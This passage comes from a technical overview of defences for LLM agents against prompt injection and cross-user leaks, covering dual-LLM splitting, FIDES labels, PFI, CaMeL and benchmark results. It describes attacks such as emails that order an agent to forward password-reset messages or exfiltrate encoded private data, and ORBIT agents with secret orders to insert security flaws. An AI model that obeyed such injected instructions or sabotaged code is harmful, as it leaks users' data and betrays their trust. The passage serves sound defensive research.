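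After a search, the program compares the owner of each returned entry with the person asking and discards any entries that do not match. This catches mistakes in the search, but it works only if every piece of text is labeled with the correct owner. A summary drawn from several people's entries has no single owner, so the survey requires a separate check on everyone whose entries contributed.

Partitioning can also make memory more useful. A search normally returns a fixed number of entries, and other people's entries take up places in that list. If the program discards them only after the search, very few may remain for the user. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) compared searching all of memory with searching only the part that belonged to the case at hand. Over 3,767 queries, the restricted search found more of the relevant entries, whatever the limit on the number returned,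 and led to better answers.

Just grouping one user's memories by topic also helps. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested whether seven leading models brought up personal details in unrelated conversations. Fixed groups reduced this in six models, and groups that changed with the content reduced it in all seven. The models still had all the memories, so grouping makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule any out.

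### Work that needs information to cross

Complete separation prevents some of the work that people share an agent to do. Finding a time when four people can meet requires combining their calendars, and in a negotiation each side has to learn the other's offers. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of hospitals, workplaces, campuses and households, where several people add to one memory because others will need what they record. If each nurse had a fully separate assistant, the night shift could not learn from their assistants what the day shift had observed.

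Groups also overlap. A manager who belongs to both a project team and a hiring committee may want to recall her own remarks in either setting without revealing the committee's discussions to the team. A separate store for each group would cut her off from some of her own information. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) instead describes a system that keeps one store and records an audience for each item. Before assembling the prompt, the system determines which items the people present may receive.

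Separate memories also stop users from benefiting from one another's experience. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this loss with a system called ShareMem. Each user's agent has two kinds of memory. Preferences, such as a programmer's naming conventions, stay with the user. Experiences, such as the steps for completing a kind of task, go into a common pool after a model replaces personal details with general placeholders. A pooled experience may include an instruction to look up the user's naming convention. The program limits that search to the current user's preferences, so the model cannot retrieve anyone else's.

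The researchers tested four models on web navigation, on personal services such as deliveries and travel, and on coding over many sessions. The table gives average scores for the four models.

| Memory available to the agent | Web navigation (% of steps correct) | Personal services (% of tasks completed) | Coding (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| User's own preferences | – | 22.0 | 64.6 |
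| User's own preferences and experience | 43.3 | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| Everyone's preferences and experience | – | 22.8 | 64.4 |
| User's own preferences, everyone's experience (ShareMem) | 46.5 | 24.2 | 68.6 |

The web navigation test involved no preferences, so the only difference there was whose experience the agent could use. ShareMem's advantage over a fully separate memory averaged between 1 and 3 points, which is small compared with the benefit of having a memory at all. Most users may gain even less. In web navigation, the researchers removed the user's own experience of the site being tested, and they found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience. Giving the agent other people's preferences lowered the average coding score by almost 3 points compared with separate memories. In these tests, keeping preferences separate did not lower scores and often raised them.

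ShareMem does not provide noninterference, because it is meant to let one user's experience change how the agent works for others. Hu and colleagues found that other users' preferences still interfered in some cases. A preference may remain in saved code after rewriting has removed it from the text, as with the stored conventions described earlier.

Dividing the work among agents that exchange messages can create new leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios and measured a leakage rate of 68.8% in messages between agents. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

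Harness-MU, a system for agents with several users, avoids direct messages between its isolated parts. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, divide the state of the system into one part that everyone may see and a private part for each user:

*S* = *S*<sub>share</sub> × *C*<sub>1</sub> × *C*<sub>2</sub> × … × *C*<sub>*N*</sub>

Before any model runs, ordinary code looks up what each user may see. A component called the mediator then settles conflicts by authority and writes separate instructions for each user's reply. Each user has a worker, which is a separate run of the model. It reads the shared state, that user's request and the mediator's instructions, but never another user's conversation. Finally, a checker searches each reply for protected values and replaces any unauthorized disclosure with a refusal. Information can still pass between users, but only through the shared state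 and the mediator's decisions.

On the Muses-Bench tests described earlier, Harness-MU raised the privacy score to 100% for all four models. It also answered more authorized requests than one agent handling everyone. The share rose from 60% to 99% with DeepSeek and from 26% to 59% with the GPT model. When users' instructions conflicted, the GPT model's accuracy rose from 31% to 78%.

The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the final check, DeepSeek's workers had a leak rate of 6.8% and Gemini's 6.1%, presumably because some workers could still read values their users were not allowed to see. The checker caught all of these leaks by searching for the exact protected text, ignoring capitalization, and the benchmark counted leaks the same way. A reply that gave a salary of $91,500 as "a little over ninety thousand" would have passed both.

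## How does a quarantined model keep untrusted text away from the planner?

Some model has to read a stranger's email for an agent to summarise it, so giving every party a separate context does not help with this kind of task. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. The planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and developers should assume that it may start obeying an attacker at any time. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models. When a tool or the quarantined model returns text, the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1 and gives the planner only the name. The planner can then have the controller pass VAR1 to a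 tool, to the quarantined model or to the user without seeing the text itself.

### One task in two designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the last three emails and send the summary to a Slack channel. Costa and colleagues use almost the same task to compare designs.

| Step | Ordinary agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model requests the last three emails. | The planner requests the last three emails. |
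| 2 | The program adds the full text of the emails to the context. | The controller stores the emails as VAR1 and tells the planner the name. |
| 3 | The model writes a summary. | The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes it, and the controller stores it as VAR2. |
| 4 | The model requests a Slack message containing its summary. | The planner requests a Slack message containing VAR2. The controller fills in the text and sends it. |

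Suppose one of the emails says to ignore the user and forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address. The ordinary agent may do so, as in the earlier example of a hijacked inbox. In the split agent, only the quarantined model reads that email. That model may obey and write a tool request, but the controller just stores its output as text in VAR2. The planner's request to send the Slack message stays the same whatever the emails contain.

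The protection depends on the controller never letting untrusted text reach the planner. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", partly because each new feature gives developers another chance to let that text through by mistake, and a single mistake can remove the protection.

### What an attacker can still change

The attacker can no longer choose the tool calls, but can often choose their contents. In the Slack example, Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The email could also get the model to write a false summary or one with a phishing link, and the controller would post it in the user's name. The attacker can't change the channel, but only because the user named it in the request.

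The danger is greater when the destination comes from untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses the quarantined model to find an email address in a document, then sends a message to the stored result. If the document causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the planner cannot detect the change. AgentDojo's request to invite Dora, whose address is on her website, has the same weakness. *CapLite* (2026) prevents this by requiring the arguments of planned calls to match the user's request exactly, but that rule would also block an address that the user asked the agent to look up.

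Confidential information can escape too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the quarantined model reads a stranger's email and the user's private notes, and an injection makes it quote the notes in a reply that the agent then sends. Both sources were in the same context, which the split was meant to avoid. Using a fresh quarantined context for each source would prevent this leak. The planner could still send a payroll file stored as VAR1 to the wrong colleague, because it can send the file without reading it and the variable name doesn't record who may see the contents.

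An attacker can also trick the user into leaking private data. Willison imagines an email that makes the quarantined model encode private text as a meaningless-looking string and output instructions for the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. Users can also expose the planner to an attack by pasting hostile text into their own requests, because the planner treats whatever the user writes as trusted. For the same reason, the pattern does not protect colleagues who share a planner from one another, unless the developer treats each colleague's messages as untrusted when the agent works for somebody else.

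Willison later welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, as a fix for the flaw in his design. CaMeL checks where each value came from and where it may go.

### Tasks that a variable name cannot support

If the planner receives only names, it must choose a sequence of tool calls that works whatever the data turns out to be. Costa and colleagues call tasks that can be done this way data independent. They classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as needing only tool calls that pass data along, and another 51 as also needing a quarantined model to process text. The other 20 are data dependent, meaning the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

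In one test, a planner running GPT-4o could pass variables but had no quarantined model and no way to look inside them. It allowed no successful injections, compared with 152 for an ordinary agent, but its task completion rate was 27 to 55 percentage points lower, depending on the environment. Adding a quarantined model and letting the planner open variables freely, with no check on its later actions, raised completion in every environment but allowed 21 successful injections. So the planner needs some way to get information about the data without reading it.

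### Why a yes or no cannot hold an instruction

One of Costa and colleagues' data-dependent tasks is to check the last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The planner's next step depends only on whether a request exists, so it doesn't need to read the request. It sends the quarantined model a yes/no query and opens only the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner sends a query for the event's details, which stay in a variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

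Let *q* be the user's request, *v* the answer that the planner reads, and *f*(*q*, *v*) the action the planner then takes (strictly, the probability of each action). When *v* is a variable name, it is the same for every email, so the attacker cannot affect the action. When *v* must be yes or no, an attacker with complete control of the quarantined model can choose only between *f*(*q*, yes) and *f*(*q*, no). Either way, the planner is responding to text that the attacker did not write. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to describe a new action.

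The program has to enforce the restriction, because an injection can override an instruction to answer only yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces it by preventing the model from producing text that does not fit the specified format. Alternatively, the controller can check a finished answer against a list of permitted values, an exception Willison allowed in his original proposal.

The quarantined model's answer can still be wrong, and the harm depends on what the planner does with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and answers whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounting, but could have done the same with a real invoice. If the question were whether an email approves a payment, a wrong yes could release the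 money. In the calendar example, a wrong yes creates an event, and the attacker can also write its description.

A fixed list of options works the same way. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker cannot add an option but can pick the worst one, so every option has to be acceptable even if the attacker chooses it. Several answers together also carry more information than one. Ten yes/no answers have 1,024 combinations, and a developer is unlikely to have considered what the planner would do after each.

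FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built around labels on data, records an answer's type along with its origin. It ranks types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a calendar entry but block untrusted free text from doing so. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them, so FIDES's scores there don't measure how well constrained answers work.

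A short piece of text can carry more information than a choice from a list, but less than a summary. For a coding agent that has to use unfamiliar software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting the documentation into a strict format, with function names of at most 30 characters. In his commentary *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison doubted that this was safe, since an attacker might invent a name such as "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which alludes to a file-deletion command. Thirty letters, digits and underscores can carry almost 180 bits. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), successful attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long injections, and its design takes advantage of this. A length limit may therefore stop many current attacks, but it is not guaranteed to stop shorter ones.

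### Type-directed privilege separation

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents that restrict what the quarantined model can send to the planner. The planner may receive whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. It may also receive several of these values together, which they call a handoff. They limit the length of lists because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

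The first agent shops on a simulated website where product reviews may contain injections. For each review, the quarantined model returns two scores from 0 to 10, which together carry about seven bits: how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews, so one hostile reviewer has little influence unless few others have reviewed the product.

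Another agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots. The planner then compares those times with the user's calendar. The place and description of the meeting stay in a variable. The quarantined model never sees the calendar, so it can't reveal the user's private appointments.

Fixing software bugs was much harder to fit into restricted types, because bug reports explain problems in prose. The handoff gives a category of bug, the likely size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, given by file number and line numbers. A separate model uses this to write three repair plans. The plans can be in ordinary prose because this model has not seen the bug report or any other untrusted text. A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only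 the number of the best one, which conveys at most 1.6 bits. The final agent then works from the handoff and the chosen plan.

| Task | Model | Completion: ordinary agent | Completion: split agent | Attack success: ordinary agent | Attack success: split agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
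| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Splitting the agent did not reduce performance on the first two tasks, since a few scores or time slots contained nearly everything the planner needed. On the third task, the split agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs to find a workable handoff, so it would be difficult to build a general assistant this way if it had to handle new kinds of tasks every day.

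All the attacks in these tests needed an agent with tools to read an instruction, such as an order to create an unrelated file or a false warning that a product was illegal. The restricted types prevent that, so the zeros confirm that the software worked as designed, but they don't measure how well it resists deception. A false bug report could still send the agent to the wrong part of the code, and Jacob and colleagues treat such misinformation as a separate problem that their method does not prevent.

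### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues designed Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) to address deception as well, including the fake installation guide described earlier, which contains no instructions to the agent. PFI also separates the planner from a quarantined agent. It replaces untrusted tool results with identifiers such as #DATA0, and the planner sends the quarantined agent questions about them, specifying the format of the answer. If the user wants the date and place of a conference, the quarantined agent reads the web page and returns two values, which the planner again sees only as identifiers.

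Unlike Willison's design, PFI gives the quarantined agent limited access to tools. For instance, the developer can let it search the web or open public files, but not read the user's private documents. The quarantined agent starts each question with a fresh context, so it cannot carry over material from earlier questions.

PFI then asks the user about the risks that remain after the split. It raises an alert when the planner is about to include untrusted data in the final answer or use it in an operation forbidden to the quarantined agent, such as sending an email. The alert shows the data, its source and its intended use. PFI also raises an alert when the planner asks to read untrusted text as instructions, such as an installation guide, and reveals the text only if the user says it is trustworthy. This lets the agent do tasks that a strict split would prevent, but it removes the barrier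 between that text and the planner.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on a modified AgentDojo and on a set of tasks that involve running commands on a computer. In addition to the usual injected instructions, they included attacks that use false data. They also ran a version of PFI without the alerts or the option to read text as instructions, to stand in for an earlier system called f-secure LLM. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed without any attack succeeding.

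| Agent | AgentDojo | Computer commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12% | 0% |
| Split agent without alerts | 40% | 11% |
| PFI | 62% | 68% |

The large gap between the last two rows for computer commands suggests how much can go wrong through data alone, although part of the gap comes from tasks that the simpler version could not do. No attack succeeded against PFI with any of the four models tested, all from 2024. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI warned the user, because the user might refuse. Their result therefore shows that PFI always warned users, but not how often they would heed the warnings. PFI averaged 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked about every tool call. Willison predicted in 2023 that users who were often asked for approval would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

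PFI also failed at some tasks that the ordinary agent could do. In 108 such failures, the most common causes were the planner misusing an identifier (55%) and writing bad questions for the quarantined agent (21%). These are errors in handling an unfamiliar notation, so newer models may make fewer of them. The extra model calls raised the average running time by 63% on AgentDojo and more than tripled it for computer commands. With computer commands, when a question went unanswered, the planner often tried more commands because it could not see what had gone wrong.

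### When the planner reads a summary

Letting the planner read a summary written by the quarantined model would avoid most of this awkwardness, but Willison's original proposal expressly forbids it. A model that has read an injection may repeat it in its output, so an instruction hidden in a web page can reach the planner through the summary of that page. A summary, unlike a yes-or-no answer, has room for any instruction the attacker chooses.

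*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) tested this variant in systems of several cooperating agents. A quarantined model summarised each tool output for the agent that had called the tool. Its prompt told it to ignore instructions in the material, use neutral language to describe any it found, copy only plain facts such as file names and numbers, and warn about suspicious content. Nothing outside the model enforced these rules.

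In the clearest result, summaries reduced the share of bugs that agents fixed from 56% to 47% with no attack under way. Several agents running GPT-5.4 were working on different bugs in the same code. Of the four defences in the study, only summaries detectably reduced performance on that task. Hagag and colleagues attribute the drop to details that the summaries left out.

The effect on attacks was mixed:

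| Attack | Success without summaries | Success with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks a browsing agent to do something harmful | 36% | 9% |
| A user asks for malicious software | 11% | 9% |
| One agent has secret orders to insert a security flaw | 72% | 48% |
| Two agents have secret orders to insert a flaw together | 30% | 24% |

Only the first reduction was statistically significant. In all four rows, the harmful instruction came from the user or from an agent's own prompt, neither of which passes through the summariser. The experiments did not test injections in documents or web pages, which a quarantined model is meant to stop. The results therefore neither count against Willison's design nor show that summaries block injections. The attacks also followed fixed templates, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording a web page until its instruction survived the summary.

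## How do labels track where an agent's information came from?

A label records who may read a piece of data and how far it is trusted, which a variable name such as VAR1 does not. In information flow control, the program running the agent copies the label to whatever the agent produces from that data, and allows or blocks each action according to the labels on the data it is based on. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recent defences increasingly treat the safety of tool use as an information flow control problem. The theory behind these defences dates from the 1970s.

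### From permissions to a lattice

Ordinary file permissions control who may open a file, but not what happens to its contents afterwards. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example in which Tom lets Dick read a private file but does not want Harry to see it. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry supplied. The editor works normally, but it also makes a copy and gives Harry permission to read it, so Harry gets the contents without any permission being violated. Similarly, an agent that has read a hostile email may do the user's work while also following the attacker's instructions.

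In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning proposed controlling where information may go as well as who may open it. In her model, every piece of data has a label, and *A* ⊑ *B* means information labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. If information may flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, it may also flow from *A* to *C*. A system only has to check each step, because a series of permitted steps cannot produce a forbidden flow.

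One of her examples is a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where a label lists the kinds of record that a piece of data draws on. Medical information may flow to any place whose label includes "medical". Information may not flow between a place labeled only "medical" and one labeled only "financial", because neither label is stricter than the other. A report that combines medical and financial records may go only to a place whose label includes both.

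The label of the combined report is the join of its sources' labels, written *A* ⊔ *B*. The join has to be at least as strict as each source:

*A* ⊑ *A* ⊔ *B* and *B* ⊑ *A* ⊔ *B*

It also has to be no stricter than necessary. If both sources could go to a place labelled *C*, their combination can go there too:

if *A* ⊑ *C* and *B* ⊑ *C*, then *A* ⊔ *B* ⊑ *C*

A lattice is an ordered set in which every two members have a least upper bound, called the join, and a greatest lower bound. Tracking labels through an agent requires only the join.

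Two other models from the 1970s turn the idea into rules for running programs. The Bell-LaPadula model, which began in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), protects confidentiality by letting a program read only data at or below its own secrecy level and write only to places at or above it. Biba's model protects integrity by letting a program read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy. Sandhu points out that these are the same rules with the order reversed, so a single lattice can handle both if untrusted data ranks as more restricted than trusted data.

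### Readers and writers in one inbox

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding labels to real agents, gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't yet allowed to see the figures, has also written. Even without an attack, the agent might helpfully include the figures in its reply to Marco.

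Here the label on each email is the set of people who may read it. A smaller set is stricter, so the join of two sets is their intersection, meaning the people who appear in both. A reply written after the agent has read both emails has this label:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would already know the figures, and the calculation would be:

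{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent could then reply to Marco without asking Alex. It still could not send the same text to Priya, who has not seen Marco's email.

The label reflects what the agent has read, regardless of what it then writes. In the original example, a reply that said only "Thanks, Alex will be in touch" would also have the label {Alex}, and the program would block it. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, it could have sent the same reply.

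Integrity works the other way round. Costa and colleagues label data with the set of people who could have written it. A larger set is stricter, because more people could have tampered with the data, so the join is the union. For text drawn from both emails it is:

{Priya} ∪ {Marco} = {Priya, Marco}

If only Priya may supply figures for the company's sales report, the agent can't put this text in it. Copying Marco on Priya's email would make no difference, since that lets him read her words but not change them.

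Many systems use a simpler version in which data is either public or private, and either trusted or untrusted. Microsoft applies it to the GitHub connector described earlier. A stranger's issue in a public repository is untrusted and public, and a private repository is trusted and private. After an agent reads both, its context is untrusted and private. The policy then prevents the agent from posting in public, because posting would complete Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption.

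### Taint tracking in the agent loop

Taint tracking is the process of passing labels on while the agent runs. Costa and colleagues build it into the ordinary agent loop by keeping one label for the whole context. Whenever a tool returns a result, the program raises the context's label to cover it:

*ℓ*<sub>context</sub> ← *ℓ*<sub>context</sub> ⊔ *ℓ*<sub>result</sub>

When the model requests a tool call, the program gives the request the label of everything the model has just read. It then makes the call only if a policy allows a call with that label.

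Suppose Alex's company treats mail from colleagues as trusted, and Alex's inbox also contains an email from a stranger. The table shows how the context's label changes as the agent reads.

| The agent reads | Who may read the context | Integrity | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Anyone | Trusted | Anything Alex has authorized |
| Priya's email | {Alex, Priya} | Trusted | Reply to Priya, change Alex's private calendar |
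| Marco's email | {Alex} | Trusted | Change Alex's private calendar, report to Alex |
| The stranger's email | {Alex} | Untrusted | Read more mail, report to Alex |

The result of a tool call gets the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written to gets the same label. The agent therefore can't remove a label by saving text to a file and reading it back.

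### Why one email restricts every later action

In the last row of the table, the agent can no longer move a calendar entry, even if Alex asked for the change at the start and the stranger's email is about something else. The program can't determine which parts of the context affected the model's decision, so it has to treat the email as one of them. Sandhu describes the same reasoning for older systems, where security designers who don't know what a program does with its inputs assume that anything it reads may end up in anything it writes.

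Labels can often track information more precisely in ordinary software. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, such as copying a value, from implicit ones, in which a value determines whether something else happens. If a program sets *b* to 0 only when *a* is 0, *b* may reveal something about *a* even though nothing was copied. She describes a machine designed by Fenton that handles implicit flows by giving the running program its own label. The label rises when the program enters a branch that depends on secret data and falls again when it leaves.

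The machine can lower the label because the program's text shows where the branch ends. A model's reasoning has no such boundary, and an email may affect a decision many steps later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that a model may rewrite or summarise untrusted text, so searching the model's output for matching words is not enough. The text may also determine which tool the model calls next without appearing in the call. For example, an agent might call a tool because an email contains the word "urgent".

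An agent's context is therefore more like a process in Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, another early system that Denning describes. Each process had a label that combined the labels of everything it had read and never became less restrictive. *SPA* (2026), an agent system, combines labels in the same way but also adds a label for control flow, as Fenton did, because its agent writes a plan with explicit branches before acting.

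*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this caution can lead to "label creep", in which labels become so strict that the agent is unusable. A single unnecessary tool call can cause this. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o requested a list of Slack channels although the user had already named the one it needed. The list contained untrusted text, which lowered the context's integrity.

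One remedy is to identify which parts of the context influenced the model's response. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for these messages, then has the model respond again with only them in its context. The new response can have a less strict label because the other messages were not in the context. A related system, RTBAS, estimates influence from the model's attention (a measure of how it weights different parts of its input) or from another model's judgment. An estimate of influence can be wrong, and if the system leaves out a label that should have applied, the policy may allow a harmful action.

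### How FIDES keeps the context's label low

FIDES avoids having to estimate influence by controlling what the planner reads. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares its label with the context's. If reading the result would not raise the context's label, the planner sees it in full. Otherwise, FIDES stores it in a variable with its label and shows the planner only the variable's name:

hide the result if *ℓ*<sub>result</sub> ⋢ *ℓ*<sub>context</sub>

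Willison's original design hides all tool results from the planner. FIDES lets the planner see more of them and is no less secure, because the labels on these additional results are no stricter than those on what the planner has already read. For example, if the context is already untrusted, hiding another untrusted web page would not restore any permissions.

FIDES decides separately for each part of a result whether to show it to the planner or replace it with a variable. The planner might see when an email arrived but get variables in place of its subject and body. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The channel names are untrusted, so the planner sees only variables. It requests the messages in each channel, sees variables in place of their senders and text, and finds that one list is empty. It then adds Alice to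 that channel without reading the channel's name. An outsider who can post messages could still change which channel has the fewest, and these labels don't track that influence.

Hiding only some fields can also lead the planner to act on incomplete information. In a banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see dates and amounts, which were trusted, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. The policy allowed the change because the planner had read nothing untrusted, but Costa and colleagues consider the decision a mistake.

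When the planner queries the quarantined model about a variable, FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. The new variable's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables the quarantined model read. The planner can also open a variable itself, but the context then takes on that variable's label, and the same restrictions apply as before.

In Alex's inbox, this would allow different replies to have different labels. FIDES could store Priya's and Marco's emails in separate variables, leaving the planner's context readable by anyone. If the planner had the quarantined model draft a reply from Marco's email alone, the draft would be readable by Alex and Marco and could go to Marco. A draft based on both emails would be readable only by Alex. But the planner would have to decide which emails the quarantined model should use without having read them.

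Costa and colleagues did not test this use of variables. In their AgentDojo experiments, FIDES hid data only when the data was less trusted than the context, and relied on its policies to protect confidentiality.

### Two policies for tool calls

FIDES's policy on consequential actions applies to calls that change something important, such as a bank transfer. The program allows the call only if both the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data:

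*ℓ*<sub>call</sub> ⊔ *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub> is trusted

Here *ℓ*<sub>call</sub> is the label of the context in which the planner chose the tool, and *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> to *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub> are the labels of the arguments. An ordinary agent has only one label for the context and all the arguments. Variables let FIDES label them separately, so a developer can relax the rule for a particular argument. For example, a policy on sending messages could require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but let the message include results from a web search.

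The policy on permitted readers applies to calls that send information somewhere. If *S* is the set of people who may read the information and *R* is the set of people who will receive it, the program allows the call only if

*R* ⊆ *S*

Every recipient must already have permission to read what the agent is sending. This rule prevents the earlier mistake of sending a payroll file to the wrong colleague, because the label stays with the file and the program checks it against the recipient before sending.

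A developer can require either policy or both. Costa and colleagues used three combinations in their tests:

| Condition for allowing the call | Examples |
|---|---|
| The recipients may read the data, or the planner's context is trusted | Sending an email, posting in Slack, creating a calendar event |
| The planner's context is trusted | Sending money, changing a password, deleting a file |
| The recipients may read the data, and the planner's context is trusted | Adding people to a calendar event |

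Unlike the general policies, these versions block messages that contain untrusted links, which could carry data out. They also check only whether the planner's context is trusted and ignore the integrity of the arguments. This lets the agent pay a bill whose details are in an untrusted file, but anyone who can alter the file could change the account number.

The rule for sending email would not reliably protect Priya's sales figures. It lets the agent send private information to anyone as long as the planner's context is trusted, assuming the user intended the disclosure. This assumption is reasonable if attackers are the only concern, because their text would make the context untrusted. But if the company trusts its employees' emails, the agent's context stays trusted after it reads emails from both Priya and Marco, and the rule would let it send Marco the figures by mistake. To prevent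 such accidents, the permitted-readers policy must also apply in trusted contexts.

When a call fails a check, FIDES notifies the planner, which can then try another approach. Microsoft's version can also prompt the user, showing where untrusted data came from or who would gain access to the information.

### Where the first labels come from

All of this depends on somebody labelling the data correctly. Costa and colleagues suggest taking an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. This is easy to automate, but the resulting list may be out of date. If Priya had forwarded her preview to Marco separately, the label on Alex's copy would still exclude him, and the agent would withhold figures he already had, which is inconvenient but safe.

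Mistakes about integrity can be more dangerous. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a system could treat the address as trusted even if the message is not. Microsoft labels everything in private GitHub repositories as trusted, which means trusting everyone who can write to them. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system could upgrade an untrusted document to trusted after a prompt-injection detector has checked it. If an attack got past the detector, the document would be labeled trusted, and the consequential-actions policy would no longer block the actions the attack led to.

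AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every injection, but the researchers had chosen the labels knowing where the attacks would be. The experiment tests whether FIDES enforces correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often a company would label its own mail and files correctly.

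## How do plans fixed in advance and capabilities limit where data can go?

FIDES has to control what its planner reads because the planner chooses each step after seeing earlier results. A planner can instead turn the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any email, file or web page. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to their boss, John Doe. The planner writes a program in advance that reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe. As in the split agent described earlier, an injection in a calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the address or add another email, because the planner has already fixed those parts of the program.

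A program's control flow is the choice and order of its steps, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity for agents as making only the tool calls in a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan has branches, untrusted data can select one but can't add new ones.

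Planning ahead also makes labels more precise. In the ordinary agent loop, one stranger's email restricts every later action because it could have influenced any of them. If the planner has read only the user's request, the email cannot have influenced the plan, so it restricts only the steps that use it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) gives this precision as the reason its system, GAAP, plans ahead.

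### Planning one step at a time

An earlier design, the f-secure LLM system, protects the choice of steps without fixing them all at the start. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) divide the agent into a planner, which writes one step at a time, and an executor, which carries out each step. A security monitor lets the planner read results only if they come from trusted sources.

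The monitor checks each item in a result separately. Suppose the user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. Two of the emails come from co-workers and one from an attacker. The planner can read the co-workers' emails and decide whether to notify the manager, but it never sees the attacker's.

Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted information cannot affect the plan. Let *q* be the user's request and *π* a sequence of steps, and let *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> be two collections of information that differ only in their untrusted parts. Then

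Pr(*π* | *q*, *Q*<sub>1</sub>) = Pr(*π* | *q*, *Q*<sub>2</sub>)

This is noninterference applied to the agent's choice of steps. An attacker who rewrites every untrusted email cannot make any sequence of steps more or less likely. But the proof doesn't cover the data those steps use. According to *SPA*, f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call, so a correctly chosen step can still run on an attacker's data.

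### CaMeL's programs and capabilities

CaMeL was designed to protect the data as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
message = latest_email()
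address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

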